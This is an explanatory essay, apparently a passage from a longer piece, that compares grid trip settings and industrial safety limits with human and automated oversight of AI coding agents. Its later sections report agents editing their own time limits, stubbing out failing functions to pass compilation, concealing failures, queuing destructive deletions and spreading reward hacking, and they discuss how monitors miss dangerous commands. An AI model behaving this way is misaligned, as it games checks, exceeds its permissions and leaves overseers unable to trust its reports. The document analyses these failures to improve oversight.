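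The timeline comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and from a summary of the full report, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate twice. Operators reconnect lines and cut exports, which stops the oscillations but raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants begin to reduce their output, by about 500 MW in total, and absorb less reactive power |
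| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW begins to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

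Operators had several ways to lower the voltage, but these were too slow. They switched shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically, according to Bialek. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) reports that the operators had also ordered a gas plant in the south to start, but that it needed an hour and a half. The voltage was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's final report (2026).

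Power plants can respond much faster, but Spain made little use of this. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so when output fell they absorbed less, whatever the voltage. Conventional plants were supposed to adjust to the voltage, but several large ones met the required level less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for missing it.

An overvoltage trip disconnects a plant to protect its equipment, and a healthy grid can usually manage without one plant. But each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and reduced the current in the lines, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants. The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When it tripped, the grid voltage nearby rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV.

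A simplified model, with invented numbers, shows when such trips spread. Suppose each trip raises the voltage by δ kilovolts, and m plants have trip settings within each kilovolt above the present voltage. The first trip then causes m·δ more, each of those causes another m·δ, and so on. If m·δ is below 1, the total number of trips is

1/(1 − m·δ)

With m = 5 and δ = 0.1, two plants trip on average. With δ = 0.2 or more, the trips continue until no plants are left. Engineers can prevent this by adding equipment that absorbs reactive power, which reduces δ, or by setting the trip voltages further above the operating voltage. Spain had little room to do the latter because it allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

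The last automatic defence also failed to help. When too little generation remained, the frequency fell and the grid disconnected customers to restore the balance. This helps in an ordinary shortage, but here it removed more equipment that absorbed reactive power, which raised the voltage. Bialek notes that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout. The trips on the lines to France did keep the collapse from spreading to the rest of Europe.

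The companies disagree about the cause. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says the first plants disconnected incorrectly, because the grid voltage was within the legal range. EPRI, a research institute that reviewed the blackout for the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, points to long-standing problems with voltage control across the system. Each explanation favours the organisation that gave it or paid for it. The independent panel found evidence for both. Many trip settings did not match the rules or the grid's needs, and the panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel could not determine why most of the plants in the third group disconnected.

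### Where to put limits and who may change them

A limit works best at the last point before an action takes effect. Knight checked orders before they reached its router, but the error arose inside the router, so those checks could not stop it.

A limit that suits one machine can still be wrong for the whole system. Each Spanish plant's owner could set a cautious trip without knowing how many other plants would disconnect at about the same voltage, so someone responsible for the whole system has to review the settings together. The ENTSO-E panel recommends that grid operators check generators' trip settings and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, before a faulty setting contributes to a larger failure.

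The fast layer should not be able to loosen its own limits. People who can loosen them should first test and record the change, as the Perseverance team did when it ran thousands of simulated drives before raising the rover's tilt limit for planning. Letting anyone tighten a limit can also be unsafe. For example, a plant that trips at a lower voltage protects itself better but makes the grid more fragile.

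### False trips and unsafe stops

Suppose a plant needs a trip once in ten years, but the trip also acts falsely twice a year. Then 20 of every 21 trips are false, and an operator who assumes that the next one is false will usually be right. Operators are then tempted to bypass the device, particularly if each trip stops production for a day. If the trip has a PFD of 0.005, bypassing it for just 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time, triples the PFD to about 0.015.

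Designers sometimes weaken an automatic limit to avoid false alarms. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had made the software hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the danger. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds. Uber was relying on the safety driver to step in, but the driver was looking away.

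Voting among sensors is a better way to reduce false trips because it needn't slow the response much. A short delay can also be reasonable if the equipment can tolerate the condition for that long. Some Spanish plants, for example, tripped instantly on voltage spikes that might have passed. When people have to bypass a trip for maintenance, the bypass should expire automatically, and someone should watch the process until it does.

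Stopping can also be dangerous. A nuclear reactor that has just shut down still produces about 6% of its full-power heat, so it needs cooling for days. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but the tsunami cut off their cooling and three melted down. An automatic block at Knight would have stopped new orders but left the firm holding whatever it had already bought. Designers therefore have to work out what the machine will still need after it stops, such as cooling or someone to sell unwanted shares. If the machine cannot stop safely, as with an aircraft in flight, the limit has to restrict it while it keeps running.

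## Approving AI agents that act faster than people can review

An automatic limit works when someone can define the danger in advance, such as the level at which a tank overflows. This is often difficult with AI agents. A command that deletes a folder may be what the user wanted or a serious mistake, depending on the folder and the request. Many agent products have therefore asked a person to approve actions one at a time, but agents can now produce work much faster than anyone can read it.

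*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used up to 64 copies of the company's model Claude at once to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the new version added about 1,009,000 lines. One engineer supervised the whole job, which took 11 days. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

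People review code far more slowly than AI agents can write it. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed data on 617 programs and found that developers who reviewed at most 200 lines an hour caught more than half of the defects. In a study that Conley quotes, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects than average in 87% of cases. Reviewers also find far fewer defects per line when they review more than 200 lines at once, according to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*.

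At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or almost two and a half years of 40-hour weeks, to read Bun's new lines once. In 11 eight-hour days, they would read less than 2% of them. Keeping up with the agents at their peak would take 390 people. A translation is easier to check than new code because the reviewer can compare it with the original, but even at ten times the speed, one person would need three months.

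Sumner instead supervised the process that produced the code. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For every change, two more copies of Claude received only the changed lines, with instructions to find faults. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, compared the new version's behaviour with the old one's. When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions and let them redo the work. Sumner also read much of the code and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies.

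The new version still had 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. One came from a line of code that the compiler included in test builds but left out of release builds. The team has since fixed all 19. This is a good result for such a large change, but few tasks have a working original to copy and a million existing checks.

Other teams seem to cope with the extra volume by reviewing less. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, merges without review rose by 31%, and the median review took more than five times as long. Faros sells software to such teams, so its figures call for some caution.

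### How many reviewers an agent needs

Suppose a group of agents sends 120 approval requests an hour, and each takes three minutes to check carefully. That makes 360 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy six reviewers at once. Keeping six reviewers on duty day and night requires about 25 people working 40-hour weeks.

Six reviewers are too few in practice because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random and checks average three minutes but vary in length, the queue for six reviewers tends to keep growing. With seven reviewers, a request waits almost two minutes on average for review, and with eight, about half a minute. A report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene among the failures organisations should plan for.

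A single reviewer can carefully check only 20 of the 120 requests that arrive each hour. To answer all 120, the reviewer can spend only 30 seconds on each. If the agents instead ask about one action in ten, the reviewer gets 12 requests an hour and is busy 60% of the time. Requests still wait about four and a half minutes on average, so the agents need other work to do in the meantime.

### What people catch when they approve each action

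People who answer many approval requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests from its programming agent, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review an agent's requests. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with the agent, and in each session the firm replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

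The results also show that a person might add little to such a check. The check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both the check and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than real users to be careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify making the automated check its default. Still, the decline over a session fits the older finding that people monitor poorly when problems are rare.

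Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

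Interruptions might also rise simply because approvals fall, since someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. As Anthropic notes, some people may also just have changed a default setting they disliked. The Decoder concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. None of these figures measures whether people interrupted the agent in time to prevent a mistake.

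### What a person can approve instead

A person who can't check every action can approve something larger than a single action or check less often. These options differ in what the person needs to know, how long the agent has to wait and which mistakes get through.

| What the person reviews | What they need | Delay | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | The goal, the steps, and the files or accounts involved | One wait at the start | A misunderstood goal or a poor method | Departures from the plan |
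| A permitted range | A list of allowed tools, places and amounts | None inside the range | Any action outside the range | Harmful actions inside it |
| A checkpoint before an irreversible step | The exact step and its likely effects | A wait at each such step | Mistakes that people can still prevent | Steps that nobody marked as irreversible |
| A sample afterwards | Complete records of some actions | None | Frequent faults | Rare faults, and harm already done |

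People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests to run a command. Some of these rejections are probably changes of mind, so they don't measure how many mistakes people find. Osmani describes a solo developer who runs 20 to 30 agents at once and puts most of the effort into detailed plans. An automated check then examines the code before it is added to the program. Osmani warns that this would be risky for a team whose program is old, complicated and has many users.

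Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between the goal, the plan and the result. Their example is The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster.

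A permitted range prevents this if the agent can't edit the limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written "behavioral envelope" that specifies which tools and data each agent may use and where it must stop and wait for a person. Separate software enforces the envelope while the agents run. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of some parts.

The most an agent can waste depends on how fast it can spend and how long its owner takes to notice and stop it. If an agent can spend at most $20 an hour, and its owner checks every eight hours and needs half an hour to block the card, it can waste at most $170. A limit of $20 per purchase would not cap the loss, since the agent could make any number of purchases.

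Users often make the permitted range too wide to be of much use. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Claude Code now ignores these broad rules while its automated check is on. Users can also set "hard denies", which are actions the check is never allowed to approve.

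Checkpoints reserve human attention for the steps that matter most. According to Passi and Singh, OpenAI promises that its ChatGPT agent asks permission before "actions of consequence". The request has to come before the action, because a person can't use it to stop a payment that has already gone through. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 gave clear information about the tools, but only six clearly explained where a person could stop the agent, and only two clearly explained how to recover from a wrong action. Outsiders can't tell whether the other systems lack such controls or have them but don't describe them.

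Whether a step can be undone may also depend on its destination. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine and easy to undo, but uploading it to a public site may reveal secrets permanently. Anthropic's check therefore looks up whether the destination is public before the upload starts.

Sampling costs the agent no time but finds rare faults slowly. If a fraction p of the agent's actions are harmful and the reviewer recognises every harmful one, a random sample of n contains at least one with probability

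1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of actions are harmful (p = 1%), a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of containing a harmful action, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Checking 300 actions at three minutes each takes 15 hours. In that time, agents working at 120 actions an hour take 1,800 more, about 18 of them harmful. A reviewer who recognises only half of the harmful actions needs a sample twice as large to have the same chance of finding one. Osmani recommends sorting changes by risk instead of sampling them evenly, so that a change to a payment system gets several checks and a person's attention, while a change to a minor setting gets a quick look.

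### Before and after the action, or during it

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue for moving most oversight to before and after the agent's work. They reason that monitoring every action defeats the purpose of delegating, so the supervisor should put more effort into planning, teaching and learning, three of Sheridan's five functions of a supervisor.

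Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the researcher had to approve every reply, the agent would save little time, but a researcher who checked only monthly totals could miss a breach of confidence. Baum and colleagues want the researcher to first write an agenda with rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards the researcher reads the records and improves the agenda. Someone has to write down for the agent many of the group's norms that a human assistant would pick up at work.

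Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can foresee enough. Agents are useful because they choose their own steps, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and someone has to judge what the agent does while it is running. Current products make this hard because users have to follow a long, fast stream of commands, reasoning and results while trying to do their own work. Users also lose practice in judging such work, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may lose the ability to notice what is missing from one.

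Both sides reject approving every step as a general solution, though Baum and colleagues keep some intervention during the work through their stopping conditions. They differ mainly on how much people can specify beforehand. The experiment with dangerous commands supports Baum and colleagues on one point, since moment-by-moment approval caught very little even when the danger was clear. But their approach also needs someone who can recognise a mistake in the records afterwards, an ability that Mitchell and colleagues expect to decline. Mitchell and colleagues' suggested remedies, including deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and regular practice without the agent, would therefore be useful under either approach.

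Baum and colleagues also disagree with Passi and Singh about responsibility. Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions. Passi and Singh fear that users will become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. In their view, oversight works only if people know enough about the system, can observe and control it, and can intervene in time. Developers and employers have to provide most of this. A pause button, for instance, helps only if the user can tell when to press it. Baum and colleagues' position is reasonable for someone who can change the agent's rules and inspect its records, but it is hard to justify for an employee who can do neither.

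European law currently settles little of this. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but many agents don't fall into that category. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight rules fit badly with systems designed to work mostly without people. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

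### Automated reviewers as a middle layer

A company can put a second AI model between the agent and the person to check actions at the agent's speed. In August 2026 Anthropic made such a check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

The agent may read files and edit the current project without a check, because the user can undo the edits with version control, which records every change. Most other actions go to the reviewing model, which applies more than 20 rules, such as those against permanently deleting data, sending internal data elsewhere or switching off logs. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful.

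The check has two stages. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage re-examines only flagged actions, reducing the false alarm rate to 0.4%. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over, much as a robot's sequencer calls the planner when its own methods fail. If nobody is available, the session ends.

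In an early test on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the full check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

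Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, and reduced the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

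Several reviewers can do better than one if they make different mistakes. Osmani describes a trial in which an engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 proposed changes. Of the 617 places the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. Not every flag marks a real fault, but the small overlap suggests that each tool alone misses a lot. Reviewers built on similar models may all miss the same faults, so more copies of one model help less.

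Automated review leaves people to make the decisions that depend on what they want. A reviewing model can find a fault in a new feature, but a person has to decide whether the feature is worth having. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

Somebody has to check the reviewer too. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in a statement of research priorities that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. One remedy is to test the reviewer regularly, as a chemical plant tests its trips. A company could insert harmless copies of dangerous commands and count how many the reviewer blocks. The result would apply only to the kinds of danger the testers thought of, and an agent or reviewer that recognises a test might behave differently.

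### Does the comparison with control systems hold?

A refinery's upper control layers can work slowly because the layers below them have several properties that AI agents usually lack unless designers add them.

Engineers know how fast a tank can fill, so they can work out how often someone has to check it. The speed at which an agent can cause harm is harder to bound, because a single command can use up the whole safety margin. In one case Anthropic describes, an agent tried to stop processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked the commands before they ran. Caps on spending, on the number of files an agent may delete and on the machines it can reach put a known limit on how fast it can cause harm, but only for the kinds of harm they cover.

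AI agents, like other learned systems, have no guaranteed bound on their tracking error. They can also follow an instruction literally and defeat its purpose. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, or translate into a program that can run, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Measured by compile errors, the tracking error was shrinking, but the program was getting worse. Bun's tests would have exposed the empty functions later, and Sumner's reviewers soon got a rule against such workarounds.

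The upper layer also needs accurate reports. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons that had not driven their actions. Shi and DiFranzo add that the same system often both does the work and produces the evidence that it went well. Supervisors should rely on records that the agent can't write, such as test results, bank statements and the system's own logs. A tank needs a high-level switch separate from its main gauge for the same reason.

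Slow review is much safer if people can undo mistakes. Programming suits agents partly because a developer can restore yesterday's version of a file. A sent message or a published password can't be taken back, and many tasks mix reversible and irreversible steps. Designers can make more steps reversible by holding e-mails for an hour before sending them or moving deleted files to a folder that empties after a month. These delays give the reviewer more time, but they don't help with faults that stay hidden longer than the delay.

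The largest difference from a control loop is that agents may change their behaviour in response to supervision, whereas a valve controller works the same way whatever the operator accepted yesterday. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The experiments measured reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

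Correcting an error in a control loop makes it smaller, but Vaid's results suggest that rejecting one agent's cheat may leave other agents just as likely to copy it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if three agents can read each piece of work and each copies a cheat 40% of the time, every cheat leads to 1.2 more on average and cheating spreads, as the trips did in the Spanish grid. If only two agents can read it, the average is 0.8 and the cheating dies out. Separating the agents, or removing rejected work before others can read it, might therefore reduce cheating more than rejecting cheats one at a time.

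Careless approval could also affect later models, because developers train models partly on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight may reinforce itself this way. If people approve bad work without noticing, training can reward the model for producing more of it.

### A waiting period between models

People can't tell from reviewing a new model's actions, or even its plans, whether it is safe enough to help develop the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a much slower layer for that decision, a law that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

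The wait would limit how often one model can help produce a much stronger one. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six such steps a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The wait would not limit the size of each step, so a large jump could still go beyond what the tests cover. A developer might also avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement into several smaller ones, unless the law measured the total change since the last full review.

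AI companies have taken different positions on who should set the pace. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI published a report in June 2026 arguing that democratic governments should decide the rules, not companies acting alone, a day before Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. Amodei's later proposal largely meets OpenAI's demand by asking for legislation, but it raises another objection, that large companies may favour rules that smaller competitors find hard to meet. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (2026) in *AI leaders beg*.

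Others doubt that companies would slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that Anthropic's call was not genuine and that a slowdown was impossible, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, though supporting a call is easier than delaying a model. A legal requirement would make it harder for companies to back out, but a law in one country would not bind developers elsewhere.

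The three-month wait can be criticized as too long or too short. Some opponents reject any delay to useful technology. Supporters of an earlier open letter on pacing AI reply that they want only a temporary slowdown, and Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory, Ball, as wanting progress that is still much faster than today's. But three months may be too short for safety. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello.

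A fixed number of days also doesn't guarantee that anyone has learned enough to decide. A refinery's optimizer waits until measurements show that the plant has settled. A similar rule for AI would end the wait when the tests are complete and specify what happens if the evaluators still disagree on day 90.
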